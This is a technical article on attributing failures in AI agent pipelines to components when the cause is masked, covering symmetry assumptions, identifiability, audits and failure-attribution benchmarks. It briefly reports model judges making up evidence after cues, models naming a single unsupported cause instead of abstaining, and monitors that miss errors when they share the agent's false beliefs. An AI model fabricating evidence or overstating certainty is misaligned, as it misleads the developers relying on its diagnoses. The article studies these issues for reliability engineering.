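In many pipelines, tools raise exceptions when they fail but planners do not, so the planner's failures are masked more often, as in the 1,000 failures.

Language models that judge agent runs may make this worse. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists argument blindness, the failure to notice a wrong value in a tool call, among their possible biases. The planner usually writes those values, so a diagnoser with this weakness would have more trouble identifying the planner's failures. However, *BabelJudge* is about judges that choose the better of two runs, and the weakness may be smaller when a judge is looking for the cause of a known failure.

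The position of an error in the run also matters. For one system, Chen and colleagues' method located late errors much more often than early ones. But model judges do not always favor late steps, where the damage is visible. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) includes a set of runs on airline tasks in which the labelled step was the one where the agent gave up, on average 87 percent of the way through. In the 32 runs with at least six steps, GPT-4o chose one of the first two steps 18 times and the labelled step only six times.

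Part of that gap arose because the definitions differed: GPT-4o was looking for an early root cause, and the label marked a late one. On one set of runs, changing the prompt moved an open model's average choice from 28 to 73 percent of the way through the run. The bias can therefore be toward early or late steps, depending on the model and the prompt. Either way, failures of components that act early would have a different masking probability from failures of those that act late.

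Sets built from suspicion scores have a related problem. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues test a rule that takes the five steps with the highest scores and blames the earliest. A developer could instead keep all five steps and use their components as the candidate set. But a bad plan can make later searches look wrong too, while a bad search result does not usually make the earlier plan look wrong. The set {planner, retrieval} would then be more probable when the planner was the cause than when retrieval was. Conformal sets, which also use suspicion scores, do not guarantee symmetry either.

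Deng and colleagues' method would probably have the same bias if developers took candidate sets from its map of how errors spread. In one of their examples, the map links steps 12, 16 and 19, and the method attributes the failure to step 16. Errors can spread only to later steps, so a set of all three is more likely to come from an early error, unless the method often includes harmless earlier steps.

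A diagnoser can also be asymmetric because it habitually suspects one component. Suppose it always includes the true cause, adds the planner to 60 percent of the failures that other components cause, and adds retrieval to 20 percent. With only these two components,

Pr({planner, retrieval} | planner) = 0.2

Pr({planner, retrieval} | retrieval) = 0.6

If the two components fail equally often, retrieval is the cause of 75 percent of the failures with both in the set. The diagnoser often includes the planner when it isn't the cause but rarely does this with retrieval, so retrieval's presence in the set is stronger evidence that it was the cause. Towell gives the general formula for diagnosers that add each component independently.

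### When past blame affects the next diagnosis

C3 is the assumption that the masking probabilities do not depend on the failure rates or cause shares that the developers want to estimate. *Masked Causes of Failure in Series Systems* defends this for machines by arguing that manufacturers set a diagnostic tool's behavior before any failure occurs. For example, they set the voltage limits in a car's fault detector at the factory.

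The diagnosers that agent developers use may keep changing. Developers might tell a language model which components caused most of last month's failures, or an engineer might learn to check first the component that is usually at fault. Some evidence suggests that such information could influence a model. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) compares a model judge's verdict on an agent's run with its verdict on the same run after receiving a cue. Some verdicts changed for the worse, and a panel of three other models classified the reasons, which included using tools less well and making up evidence. A summary of past failures is a similar kind of suggestion to those cues, though it may not have the same effect.

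The estimate can feed back into the data. Suppose the planner causes 600 of every 1,000 failures and retrieval causes 400. No one can tell from the log which was at fault, and the diagnoser has time to examine only one component per failure. If it examines the component that caused the failure, it finds proof half of the time. In every other case, it reports both components. In the first month, it chooses which one to examine by tossing a coin. After that, it examines each component with probability equal to its estimated share of failures from the month before. The developers assume C2 throughout.

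| Month | Chance of examining the planner | {planner} | {retrieval} | Both | Estimated planner share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 150 | 100 | 750 | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 180 | 80 | 740 | 69% |
| 3 | 69% | 208 | 62 | 730 | 77% |
| 4 | 77% | 231 | 46 | 723 | 84% |

The first estimate is correct. The diagnoser then examines the planner more often, finds more of its failures, and so raises the next estimate. The estimate keeps rising towards 100 percent, although the true share never changes. If each component caused half of the failures, the estimate would instead stay where it started. A diagnoser that began by examining the planner 70 percent of the time would produce an estimate of 70 percent every month, and the developers might take this consistency as confirmation that the estimate was correct.

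The error in this example comes from breaking both C2 and C3. In the second month, the diagnoser identifies 30 percent of planner failures but only 20 percent of retrieval failures. If only C3 fails, the masking probabilities depend on the true shares but are still the same for every suspect in a set. The standard estimate is then still right in large samples, because it works for any masking probabilities that satisfy C2, but it doesn't use the information that those probabilities contain about the shares.

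The developers can correct the estimate in this example if they recorded how the diagnoser chose which component to examine. In the second month, it examined the planner with probability 0.6 and retrieval with probability 0.4. Dividing each component's identified failures by its probability gives 180 / 0.6 = 300 for the planner and 80 / 0.4 = 200 for retrieval, which returns the planner's share to 60 percent.

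### Correcting for unequal masking

If the developers know the masking probabilities, they can keep them in the likelihood as weights. Towell writes out this weighted likelihood for failure times. For the 1,000 failures, with p as the planner's share, it is

L(p) = (0.2p)¹⁴⁰ × (0.8(1 − p))²⁴⁰ × (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p))⁶²⁰

It is greatest at p = 0.7, the true share.

Weights that are somewhat wrong can still improve the estimate. If the developers believed that they could identify 30 percent of planner failures and 70 percent of retrieval failures, their estimate would be 64 percent. They could also see that these weights fit badly, because the weights predict about 192 reports of {planner} and there were only 140. The same check would not work on C2, which fits any three counts here.

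Developers who have only a rough idea of the masking probabilities can use Bayesian methods. They express their beliefs before seeing the data as a prior distribution, then update it with the data. For the 1,000 failures, they might believe that retrieval's failures are most likely two to four times as easy to identify as the planner's. This would put most of the probability on planner shares between about 54 and 70 percent. Grünwald and Halpern mention a method by Robins, Rotnitzky and Scharfstein that puts the prior on a single number measuring the departure from coarsening at random.

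Data on more failures would not correct a mistaken prior, because every ratio in the earlier table fits the data equally well. Yu and colleagues similarly object that models with free masking probabilities are of little use without prior information or a second investigation. Anyone reporting a Bayesian estimate should therefore also report the prior and the results under other reasonable priors.

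*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes ways to update probabilities when ordinary conditioning gives the wrong answer and the reporting rule is unknown. In one of its examples, a die is rolled and the report is always {1, 2, 3, 4} or {3, 4, 5, 6}. As with {planner, retrieval} and {retrieval, tool}, the sets overlap and no reporting rule satisfies C2. The proposed methods could help with a single incident, but they would not reveal the true masking probabilities.

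Yu and colleagues propose a model called random partition masking. An engineer chooses an inspection scheme, such as testing two parts and then stopping, and each scheme corresponds to a partition of the components. They say their model does not need the symmetry assumption. However, it assumes that the choice of scheme is independent of the cause, and they prove that this implies C2 for the candidate sets. The model therefore gives a reason to believe C2 in some cases but does not remove the need for it.

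That independence can easily fail. Yu and colleagues allow a scheme to include a user's description of the symptoms, but symptoms often depend on the cause. An engineer who sees a timeout and decides to inspect retrieval first has not chosen the scheme independently of the cause. The model would apply if the engineer chose a scheme at random before opening the log and then followed it.

### Testing symmetry with an audit

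Craiu and Duchesne provide a test of C2 for data in which engineers have audited some of the masked failures. It fits the model twice, once with the masking probabilities free to differ between suspects and once with them equal. The test statistic is

R = 2(log L_free − log L_symmetric)

A large R means that the data are much less probable under symmetry. Without an audit, the two fits to the 1,000 failures would be equally good, and R would be zero.

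If the developers audited 100 of the 620 masked failures, chosen at random, they would find the planner at fault in about 90. C2 predicts about 37, so the test would clearly reject it. The audit would also give a better estimate of the planner's share of all failures. Adding about 90 percent of the 620 to the 140 failures attributed to the planner alone gives about 70 percent of the total.

Craiu and Duchesne tried the test in simulations with 1,000 failures, three components and the 30 percent audit rate. The test rejected symmetry in every data set where it was false and in 2 to 10 percent of those where it was true, against a target of 5 percent. In the asymmetric cases, the masking probabilities within a set of candidate components differed by at most a factor of two, so the test can detect moderate asymmetry with this much data.

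They also applied it to the hard-drive data and rejected symmetry with a p-value of 0.025. This evidence may be weaker than it looks, because they used two degrees of freedom, the number of restrictions that symmetry places on the model. The data had one masked set of two causes and one of three, for which their own general formula gives three degrees of freedom. That would make the p-value about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

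If symmetry fails and an audit is too expensive, *Masked Causes of Failure in Series Systems* suggests grouping the components more coarsely until symmetry holds. In the 1,000 failures, the only coarser group is the planner and retrieval together, so the developers still wouldn't know which one to repair. Grouping is more useful in a larger pipeline, where it might combine two functions that the same team maintains.

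### A simulation in which C2 seems not to matter

Towell reports that wrongly assuming C2 made the estimates at most 9 percent less efficient, and concludes that the assumption is fairly robust. The simulated machines had three components with constant failure rates of 1, 1.5 and 2. To measure the loss of efficiency, Towell divided the typical estimation error under C2 by that of a model meant to allow for the true masking.

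The 9 percent comes from the one setting in which C2 was true. The two models should have given the same answers there, but the benchmark model, which was supposedly correct, underestimated the first component's rate by 13 percent, while the model that assumed C2 was almost exactly right. This suggests a problem with the benchmark. In the settings where C2 was false, the largest loss was about 3 percent, but the benchmark was biased there too.

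The estimates themselves show a larger effect. In the most asymmetric setting, the model that assumed C2 underestimated the first component's rate by 15 percent and overestimated the third's by 9 percent. As a result, the first component's share of causes falls from 22 to about 19 percent, and the third's rises from 44 to about 48 percent. These errors of about 3 and 4 points are much smaller than the 33-point error in the 1,000 failures.

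The difference comes from the kind of masking. Towell's simulated diagnoser always includes the component that failed, and is more likely to add the component that would have failed next than any other. Every component therefore has the same chance of being the only suspect when it is the cause, so the failures with a known cause are a fair sample of all failures. In the agent example, however, the engineer identifies 80 percent of retrieval failures and only 20 percent of planner failures.

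The asymmetry within the masked sets is also mild. In the most extreme version of this masking, the diagnoser adds only the component that would have failed next. Even then, with these failure rates, the set {1, 3} is about 1.4 times as likely when component 1 is the cause as when component 3 is. The ratio for {planner, retrieval} in the 1,000 failures is 4.

The simulation shows that C2 can be a good approximation for one family of masking rules in a three-component system. It does not cover a diagnoser that can identify some components' failures much more easily than others'. Towell suggests that the standard model may still be adequate for ranking components, because the bias may affect them all similarly. But in the 1,000 failures, the standard model ranks retrieval above the planner, although the planner causes more than twice as many.

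## When no amount of data can separate two components

Even if the candidate sets meet all three conditions, they may not determine how often each component causes failures. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. It is not identifiable if two different values give every possible data set the same probability. A larger sample reduces sampling error but cannot show which of the two values is right. The cause of a single failure can also be impossible to identify, because runs whose failures began in different components can leave identical records.

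### Components that always appear together

Suppose the research assistant fails 1,000 times. The diagnoser always recognizes the tool's failures but can never tell the planner's from retrieval's, so it reports {planner, retrieval} 700 times and {tool} 300 times. The likelihood is

L(p) ∝ (p_P + p_R)⁷⁰⁰ × p_T³⁰⁰

The shares of the planner and retrieval enter the likelihood only as a sum. The estimated sum is 70 percent, but shares of 70 and 0 percent fit the data exactly as well as 35 and 35, or 0 and 70. A million failures would give a more precise estimate of the sum but no information about the split. Yu and colleagues describe a machine with the same problem, where every failure is reported as either {1} or {2, 3}. With enough data, the estimates of component 1's share and of the total failure rate approach the true values, but any division of the remainder between components 2 and 3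 maximizes the likelihood.

A diagnoser that occasionally singles out one of the two components as the cause makes their shares of the failures identifiable, but the estimates may be too imprecise to be useful. If it finds the exact cause in 1 percent of the 700 failures, regardless of which component is at fault, the estimated split is based on seven cases and has a margin of error of about 37 percentage points. At 10 percent, the margin is about 12 points.

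Failure times may not help separate two components. In an earlier example, retrieval had a constant hazard of 0.02 per step, while the planner's rose from 0.01 at step 5 to 0.03 at step 40. If the two always appear together, the data show only their total hazard, which rises from 0.03 to 0.05. Developers who know that retrieval's hazard is constant can attribute the increase to the planner, but they still cannot tell how much of the initial 0.03 comes from each component.

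### Why separating every pair is not enough

The shares are identifiable only if, for every two components, some candidate set contains one without the other. An example with four components shows that this condition is not sufficient, although Towell stated a theorem in 2025 that it is both necessary and sufficient.

Let the assistant's monitor rewrite drafts as well as check them, so that it can introduce errors of its own. After each failure, the engineer tosses a coin to choose one of two tests, and both tests are always right:

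- The page test checks what retrieval returned. A wrong page leaves {planner, retrieval}, and a right page leaves {tool, monitor}.
- The model test repeats the run with a better language model in both the planner and the monitor. If the run now succeeds, the candidate set is {monitor, planner}. If it still fails, the set is {retrieval, tool}.

This procedure satisfies all three conditions, and the four sets separate every pair of components. For example, {planner, retrieval} contains the planner but not the tool. Now add some amount d to the shares of the planner and the tool, and subtract d from those of retrieval and the monitor. Every candidate set contains one component that gained d and one that lost it, so every sum stays the same:

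(p_P + d) + (p_R − d) = p_P + p_R

(p_R − d) + (p_T + d) = p_R + p_T

(p_T + d) + (p_M − d) = p_T + p_M

(p_M − d) + (p_P + d) = p_M + p_P

Suppose the engineer applies each test to 500 failures and reports {planner, retrieval} 300 times, {tool, monitor} 200 times, {monitor, planner} 350 times and {retrieval, tool} 150 times. All of these shares fit the counts perfectly:

| Planner | Retrieval | Tool | Monitor |
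|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| 40% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 0% | 30% | 10% |

The data cannot even show whether the planner or the monitor causes the most failures. The EM algorithm still produces an answer, but its output doesn't indicate that the answer depends on the starting point. Starting from equal shares, the algorithm settles at about 41, 19, 11 and 29 percent, but if it starts from any row of the table, it stays there.

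The correct condition uses a matrix with one row for each candidate set that can occur and one column for each component. An entry is 1 if the set contains the component and 0 if it does not:

| | Planner | Retrieval | Tool | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {planner, retrieval} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {retrieval, tool} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {tool, monitor} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {monitor, planner} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

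The shares are identifiable if this matrix has full column rank, which means that no column is a weighted sum of the others. Here the planner and tool columns add up to a column of ones, and so do the retrieval and monitor columns. The planner column therefore equals retrieval plus monitor minus tool, and the rank is three instead of four. Requiring the shares to add up to 100 percent does not add the missing equation, because the two sets from either test already cover all the components.

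The same condition applies to failure times when every component has a constant failure rate. Yu and colleagues assumed it in a 2010 paper, and *Masked Causes of Failure in Series Systems* states it for constant rates and notes that it is stricter than separating every pair. The simulations accompanying Towell's 2025 theorem could not have exposed the error because they all use three components. With three components and symmetric masking, separating every pair guarantees full rank.

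*Masked Causes of Failure in Series Systems* argues that if hazards change over time, separating every pair is enough as long as no hazard is a weighted sum of the others. This is true if each hazard is a multiple of a different power of time, but not in general. Suppose each of the four hazards is a constant plus a multiple of a different power of time. None is a weighted sum of the others, but developers could shift the constants between components, as they shifted the shares, without changing any set's total.

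Full rank does not require the diagnoser to identify the cause of any failure. Consider a diagnoser for three components that always names the true cause and one other component, chosen by a fair coin toss. If 1,000 failures produce 400 reports of {planner, retrieval}, 350 of {planner, tool} and 250 of {retrieval, tool}, the planner's estimated share is

0.40 + 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.50

The reports from retrieval and tool failures cancel out in this sum, leaving only those from planner failures. So the developers can estimate each component's share of the failures without knowing the cause of any individual failure.

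### What developers can do about it

*Masked Causes of Failure in Series Systems* suggests three remedies: merging components, assuming they are equal, or using a prior. Merging works well for components that always appear together. Developers treat the planner and retrieval as one component with a 70 percent share and don't try to divide it. Merging is more wasteful in the four-component example, because merging the planner with retrieval still leaves the tool and the monitor unidentified. Developers would have to merge those two as well, and would end up with a 60–40 split that the page test gives by itself.

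An equality assumption is reasonable for interchangeable parts, such as identical capacitors on a circuit board. It is harder to justify for components with different jobs, and the choice of which two to equate can determine the result. In the four-component example, equating the planner with retrieval gives the planner a 30 percent share, while equating the tool with the monitor gives the planner 50 percent. Yu and colleagues show that if engineers know three failure rates are in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3, they can estimate all three from failures whose causes are completely masked. The shares of one sixth, one third and one half come entirely from the assumption.

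Developers can put weaker knowledge into a prior. Suppose separate tests suggest that the tool causes between 5 and 15 percent of failures. Because only d is unknown, this also narrows the planner's share to between 35 and 45 percent. If the prior is wrong, the developers could correct it with a test that sometimes shows whether the planner was at fault, because that would raise the rank to four.

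Developers can also report a range, such as 30 to 60 percent for the planner, with sampling error added at both ends. Some differences between shares are exact even when the shares themselves are uncertain. In every row of the table of shares, the planner's share of failures is 30 percentage points higher than the tool's, and the monitor's is 10 points higher than retrieval's. Developers choosing between repairing the planner and repairing the tool therefore have enough information to decide.

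Unequal masking can sometimes separate components that always appear together, as Towell proves, provided that the developers know the masking probabilities. Return to the 700 failures caused by the planner or retrieval, and suppose the diagnoser needlessly adds the tool to 10 percent of planner failures and 60 percent of retrieval failures. If 210 of the 700 reports include the tool, the number x of planner failures satisfies

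0.1x + 0.6(700 − x) = 210

so the planner caused 420 and retrieval 280. The result is sensitive to the probabilities. If the diagnoser really adds the tool to 50 percent of retrieval failures, the planner caused only 350. If the developers must estimate the masking probabilities from the same data, Liang and Sun (2016), in *Identifiability of masking probabilities in competing risks models*, show that identifiability depends on both the structure of the data and the hazards.

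### Different origins, identical records

The origin of a single failure can be determined from its record only if the record fits no other origin. This is hard to establish in real incidents because nobody can list every run that would have left the same record. Zhu and Pu (2026) avoid this difficulty in *TelemetrySuffBench* by building pairs of failed runs whose origins differ but whose visible records can be made identical.

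The benchmark's synthetic agents update one record, such as a customer's order, and then check the result. In each failed run, a component passes on a reference to the wrong record. The reference is valid, so the agent can use it several steps later to update that record without an error, and only the final check reveals the failure. The failures come in pairs that share the task, the wrong update and the final result but differ in the component where the bad reference enters. The benchmark has 108 pairs, or 216 failures, divided equally among nine components that include planning, retrieval, memory and tool calls. It also has 96 successful runs.

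Zhu and Pu tested whether five language models could detect failed runs and locate where each fault began. With the full record, the models identified the right step in 33.8 to 97.2 percent of failures. Zhu and Pu then reduced the records to basic metadata, or to generic fields from one of two logging standards, OpenTelemetry and OpenInference. The models could still tell failed runs from successful ones, scoring at least 99.5 percent on a measure that penalizes both missed failures and false alarms. But they identified the right step in at most 0.5 percent of failures, and the right component about as often as random guessing would. In at least about 98 percent of cases, they chose the step that updated the wrong order. The reduced records leave out optional content that the standards allow developers to record, so the result applies to sparse logs, not to every log in a standard format.

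Zhu and Pu also removed one kind of information at a time from the full record. All five models scored zero without the decision content, which shows the reference each component selected. Without it, the two records in each pair are identical, so any answer is wrong for at least one of them and no diagnoser could score above 50 percent. The models scored below that limit because they nearly always chose the step that looked up the reference. Removing the table that links references to orders reduced accuracy to between 9 and 66 percent. Removing tool inputs and results did not reduce accuracy for four of the five models, perhaps because those details had drawn attention to later steps.

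A smaller test used a different fault, in which one component accepts conflicting evidence without resolving it. GPT-5.6 Sol found the origin of 23 of 25 failures with the full record and of none without the decision content. The loss is therefore not specific to one kind of fault, although one model and 25 failures are limited evidence.

### Do models admit that they cannot tell?

When two origins leave the same record, a diagnoser should abstain from naming just one. Zhu and Pu told the models to answer "insufficient evidence" in such cases and tested them on 72 pairs with identical records. When the records kept very little information, no model gave a valid answer naming a single origin. When the records kept as much information as possible while remaining identical, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single origin every time, and the other three models did so in 12.5 to 87.5 percent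 of cases. The extra detail made the models more likely to name one origin, although it did nothing to distinguish the two.

A different prompt told the models to eliminate rival origins before answering. In the population run, for example, a diagnoser that suspected the planner would look for evidence that retrieval had returned the right page. If it found none, retrieval would remain a possible cause and the diagnoser should abstain. Three models gave fewer unsupported answers with this prompt, but they also abstained more often when the record did identify the origin:

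| Model | Unsupported answers, plain prompt | Unsupported answers, elimination prompt | Needless abstention, plain prompt | Needless abstention, elimination prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 24.3% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

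Zhu and Pu also calculated how often each model either named the right origin or correctly abstained. The elimination prompt raised this rate from 74 to 86 percent for GPT-5.5 and from 93 to 97 percent for Claude Opus 5. The rate barely changed for GPT-5.6 Sol, because needless abstention offset most of the gain. It fell by about 12 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max, and the prompt did not make them more cautious. Developers should test such a prompt on their own diagnoser before relying on it.

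An unsupported answer usually harms estimates of cause shares more than a needless abstention does. If a diagnoser names the same origin for both runs in an identical pair, it is wrong at least half the time, and each wrong answer violates the containment condition (C1). An abstention only makes the failure fully masked, which loses information but does not bias the shares as long as the diagnoser abstains equally often whichever component is at fault.

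### Natural failures are harder

The same five models did much worse on 218 of the natural failures that Chen and colleagues collected. Given the agents' inputs and outputs, the models named the right step in 9.6 to 24.3 percent of cases and the right component in 16.1 to 41.7 percent. When Zhu and Pu hid the content of the records, accuracy on both measures fell to zero, and it had fallen nearly to zero on synthetic failures.

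Missing evidence may explain some of the low accuracy, because Zhu and Pu shortened long requests to 3,000 characters by removing the middle. Chen and colleagues' method had been more accurate with full traces, even though it used the older GPT-4o. Their labels also mark the step where failure became inevitable, which may not be where it began. Even so, high accuracy on one kind of synthetic fault does not guarantee similar accuracy on natural failures.

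Planted errors can also be recognizable from their wording alone. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined Who&When Pro, the benchmark of planted errors on which Deng and colleagues' method scored so well. They trained a simple classifier that scores the words of each step separately, so it cannot compare a step with anything before or after it. It found the planted error in all 311 runs of a text-game agent and in 95 percent of 3,276 runs of another system, using only the agents' written reasoning. The mistakes may be plain in the text of the faulty steps, or planting them may have left traces in the wording. Either way, a high score on these runs does not show that a diagnoser can trace a failure through a run.

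In 310 of the 311 text-game runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the planted error, which was another clue to the error's location. Xu and Gao trained small language models on these runs, and the models reached at least 99.7 percent accuracy. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps without moving the errors, the trained models' accuracy dropped by 31 to 99 percentage points. Models without this training lost at most 9 points.

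Natural failures may lack such clues. On a benchmark that mixes both kinds, a similar classifier found 66 percent of planted errors but 20 percent of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48 percent of planted errors and 55 percent of natural ones. Differences in the tasks may explain part of this gap, since all the coding failures were planted and most of the natural failures came from other kinds of agent work. Still, developers who use planted faults to measure how often a diagnoser misses or masks each component should check the results against a sample of natural failures.

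### What an honest diagnoser returns

*TelemetrySuffBench* allows only a single origin or "insufficient evidence" as an answer, but a diagnoser can usually report more. When the evidence fits several origins, it should return all of them as the candidate set and give the reason for excluding each of the other components. For the population run, it should return {planner, retrieval} and the evidence that ruled out the calculator and the monitor. Answering only "insufficient evidence" would discard that evidence and leave every component as a candidate.

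The diagnoser should also state which missing records could settle the question. For the population run, these are the search query and, if the query specified the right year, the page that retrieval returned.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a simpler rule, which is to "attribute the first upstream failure the trace can support". It also warns that one trace may support several explanations, and the rule is risky in those cases. If "support" means only that an explanation fits the trace, the rule attributes the population failure to the planner because the planner acted first. Over many failures, this would shift blame from retrieval to the planner. If "support" means that the trace rules out the alternatives, the rule identifies no component, and the candidate set is still the right answer.

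A system can sometimes act on a set of candidate causes without knowing which one is the real cause. Feng and colleagues planted errors in agents' work on mathematics problems, then restarted the failed runs from the earliest candidate step and showed the agents their failed attempt. Across three groups of 100 runs, between 68 and 77 percent then succeeded, compared with 67 to 76 percent when the agents restarted from the single most suspicious step. The differences were within the margin of error. In the group with mostly early errors, agents repeated 90 percent of the steps when they restarted from the earliest candidate and 83 percent when they restarted from the most suspicious step.

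## Pipelines that are not a series of independent components

The masked-cause likelihood for failure times assumes a series system whose components fail independently. *Masked Causes of Failure in Series Systems* notes that independence rules out common causes and components that share a load. Agent pipelines often violate both the series and independence assumptions. The simpler likelihood, which uses only success or failure, requires neither, but it does assume that each failure has exactly one cause. That assumption is wrong when a bad answer gets past a monitor, because the component that produced the answer and the monitor that missed it both caused the failure.

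### Errors that do not bring the run down

If an agent were a series system, every run that contained an error would fail. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) examined 1,828 runs of multi-agent systems for errors that did not decide the outcome. A language model labeled the errors. Two people checked 73 of the labels, and both agreed with 64. At least one such error occurred in 54 percent of the 258 successful runs and 75 percent of the 1,570 failed ones.

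Agents corrected their own errors in 20 percent of the 3,044 cases and found another route in 14 percent. A coordinating agent stepped in for 10 percent, and another agent repaired the error in 1 percent. Another 37 percent were trivial, such as duplicated work, and 18 percent spread to later steps without repair. Of the errors that spread, 51 were in runs that still succeeded.

Recovery also depends on the task. Rahman and colleagues found that coding agents often overlook their mistakes but recover because the environment gives them detailed feedback. They also found that computer-use agents notice their errors but get less feedback and stay stuck. A computer-use agent is therefore closer to a series system than a coding agent is.

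Developers can restore the series structure by counting only decisive errors as component failures. But whether an error is decisive depends on how the rest of the pipeline handles it, so the planner's failure rate then also depends on other components. For example, improving the agent that checks the planner's work would lower the planner's failure rate.

Chance also affects whether a run succeeds. Huang and colleagues restarted runs from the point of an error, both with and without a correction. For Magentic-One, uncorrected restarts of successful runs succeeded only 37 percent of the time. Corrections had no clear effect in three of the seven configurations tested, but in the other four they rescued failed runs 23 to 46 percentage points more often than plain restarts did. Many errors that the language model had judged not to be decisive were therefore decisive when tested by re-execution.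 Some of the gain may have come from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote the corrections and could have helped weaker agents with the task itself.

### A monitor fails in two ways

The research assistant's monitor can block a correct draft (a false alarm) or pass a wrong one (a miss). A false alarm is enough to ruin a good run, so it acts in series with the other components. A miss does harm only if another component has already made an error, so the monitor acts as a barrier against those errors.

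Suppose that the planner, retrieval and the tool together produce a wrong draft in 10 percent of runs. The monitor misses 20 percent of the wrong drafts and blocks 5 percent of the correct ones. In 1,000 runs, this gives:

| Draft | Passed | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The user receives a wrong answer in 20 runs and loses a good answer in 45. The rate of harmful runs is

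Pr(harm) = Pr(error) × Pr(miss | error) = 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

The miss rate in this formula has to be the monitor's miss rate on this particular agent's errors. Suppose the same language model runs both the agent and the monitor, and half of the agent's errors come from false beliefs that the monitor shares. The monitor misses all of those and 20 percent of the rest, so it misses 60 percent overall, and 6 percent of runs are harmful instead of 2 percent. Developers who had tested the monitor only on another model's errors might not expect this. These figures are invented, and developers would have to measure the real overlap on their own agent's errors.

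### What replaces cause shares

Every harmful run in this example has two necessary causes: an error and the monitor's failure to catch it. Counting both causes produces shares that add up to 200 percent, while counting only the origin of the error gives the monitor a share of zero, even when its miss rate triples. Neither method helps developers decide whether to improve the monitor.

Reliability engineers instead list the minimal combinations of faults that cause a failure, which they call minimal cut sets. A combination is minimal if no smaller part of it would be enough. A lost good answer needs only a false alarm. A wrong answer needs a miss together with an error by the planner, retrieval or the tool. Suppose no run has more than one such error, and the monitor finds the planner's errors hardest to catch:

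| Combination | Runs with the error | Share missed | Harmful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner error and miss | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |
| Retrieval error and miss | 3% | 10% | 0.3% |
| Tool error and miss | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Total | 10% | 20% | 2.0% |

The combinations account for 75, 15 and 10 percent of the harmful runs. Each harmful run contains exactly one combination, so the shares add up to 100 percent and the masked-cause likelihood can use combinations in place of components. If the log does not show whether the planner or retrieval erred, the candidate set is {planner error and miss, retrieval error and miss}.

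The planner makes half of the errors but is involved in three quarters of the harmful runs. Developers who study only harmful runs see just the errors that get past the monitor, so they also need to study the drafts it blocked to learn how often each component errs.

The most useful quantity for choosing repairs is how far each one would lower the rate of harmful runs. A perfect planner would lower it by 1.5 percentage points, perfect retrieval by 0.3, a perfect tool by 0.2 and a monitor without misses by the full 2.0. These gains add up to 4.0 points, twice the actual rate, because either a correct component or a monitor that caught the error would have prevented each harmful run. The gains from partial repairs also overlap. Halving the planner's errors prevents 0.75 points of harm and halving all the monitor's miss rates prevents 1.0, but doing both prevents about 1.4 rather than 1.75.

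A repair can also replace one kind of failure with another. If a stricter monitor halves the misses but doubles the false alarms, it prevents ten wrong answers in every 1,000 runs and blocks 45 more correct ones.

### Why components fail together

Components can fail in the same runs because they share a language model or because they share context. *AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the coordinator in Magentic-One writes a sheet of facts and a plan that influence every worker, so a wrong fact on that sheet can mislead all of them. Context can also lose information that every later step needs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, warns that an agent that compresses its history may drop a safety constraint given at the start of the task, because the constraint seems irrelevant until the agent violates it.

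Errors also propagate, so a poor query from the planner makes retrieval more likely to return a wrong page, even if retrieval works as designed. Sometimes two components each work alone but not together. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a rebuilt search index changed how the system compared documents, and retrieval began to send irrelevant ones to the language model. The pipeline's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.82 to 0.59. Every component kept passing its own health checks, and nobody noticed the problem for 11 days. To include such a failure in a candidate set, developers would have to treat the connection between retrieval and the model as a component.

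How much a repair reduces failures depends on whether the components' errors are independent. Suppose the planner and retrieval each make an error in 10 percent of runs, and either error is enough for failure. If the errors are independent, 19 percent of runs fail, and a perfect planner reduces this to 10 percent. If the errors always occur in the same runs, 10 percent of runs fail, and a perfect planner doesn't reduce this because the retrieval errors remain.

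### Independence cannot be checked from failure times and causes

It would be convenient to test for independence with the failure records themselves. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that this is impossible if the records contain only the time and cause of each failure. Whatever pattern the records show, some model with independent causes reproduces it exactly. Its hazards are

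hⱼ(t) = rate of failures from cause j at time t / fraction of systems still working at time t

Anyone can calculate these hazards, whether or not the causes are independent, and the resulting model always fits. A good fit is therefore no evidence of independence, although Tsiatis observed that researchers were often pleased to find one. Masking cannot provide that evidence, because it only removes information about the causes.

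Tsiatis gave an example with two causes of death. With the planner and retrieval in their place, the probability that the planner would last beyond time t₁ and retrieval beyond t₂ is

exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.02t₁t₂)

The last term makes retrieval and planner failures dependent. If retrieval never failed, the planner would run past time 10 without failing in 37 percent of runs (exp(−1)). Developers who assumed independence would calculate 14 percent (exp(−2)) from the same system's failures, and more data would not reveal the mistake.

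The records still show correctly how often each component caused a failure, but predicting what would happen after a repair depends on assuming independence. Without that assumption, developers can give a range. Bedford and Meilijson, in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, discuss the same problem for a machine with two failure modes and credit Peterson with the sharpest possible bounds. Suppose that of 1,000 runs, 600 get past step 10, the planner ends 250 before then, and retrieval ends the other 150 before then. With perfect retrieval, the planner might have ended anywhere from none to all of those 150 runs, so between 60 and 75 percent of all runs would get past step 10.

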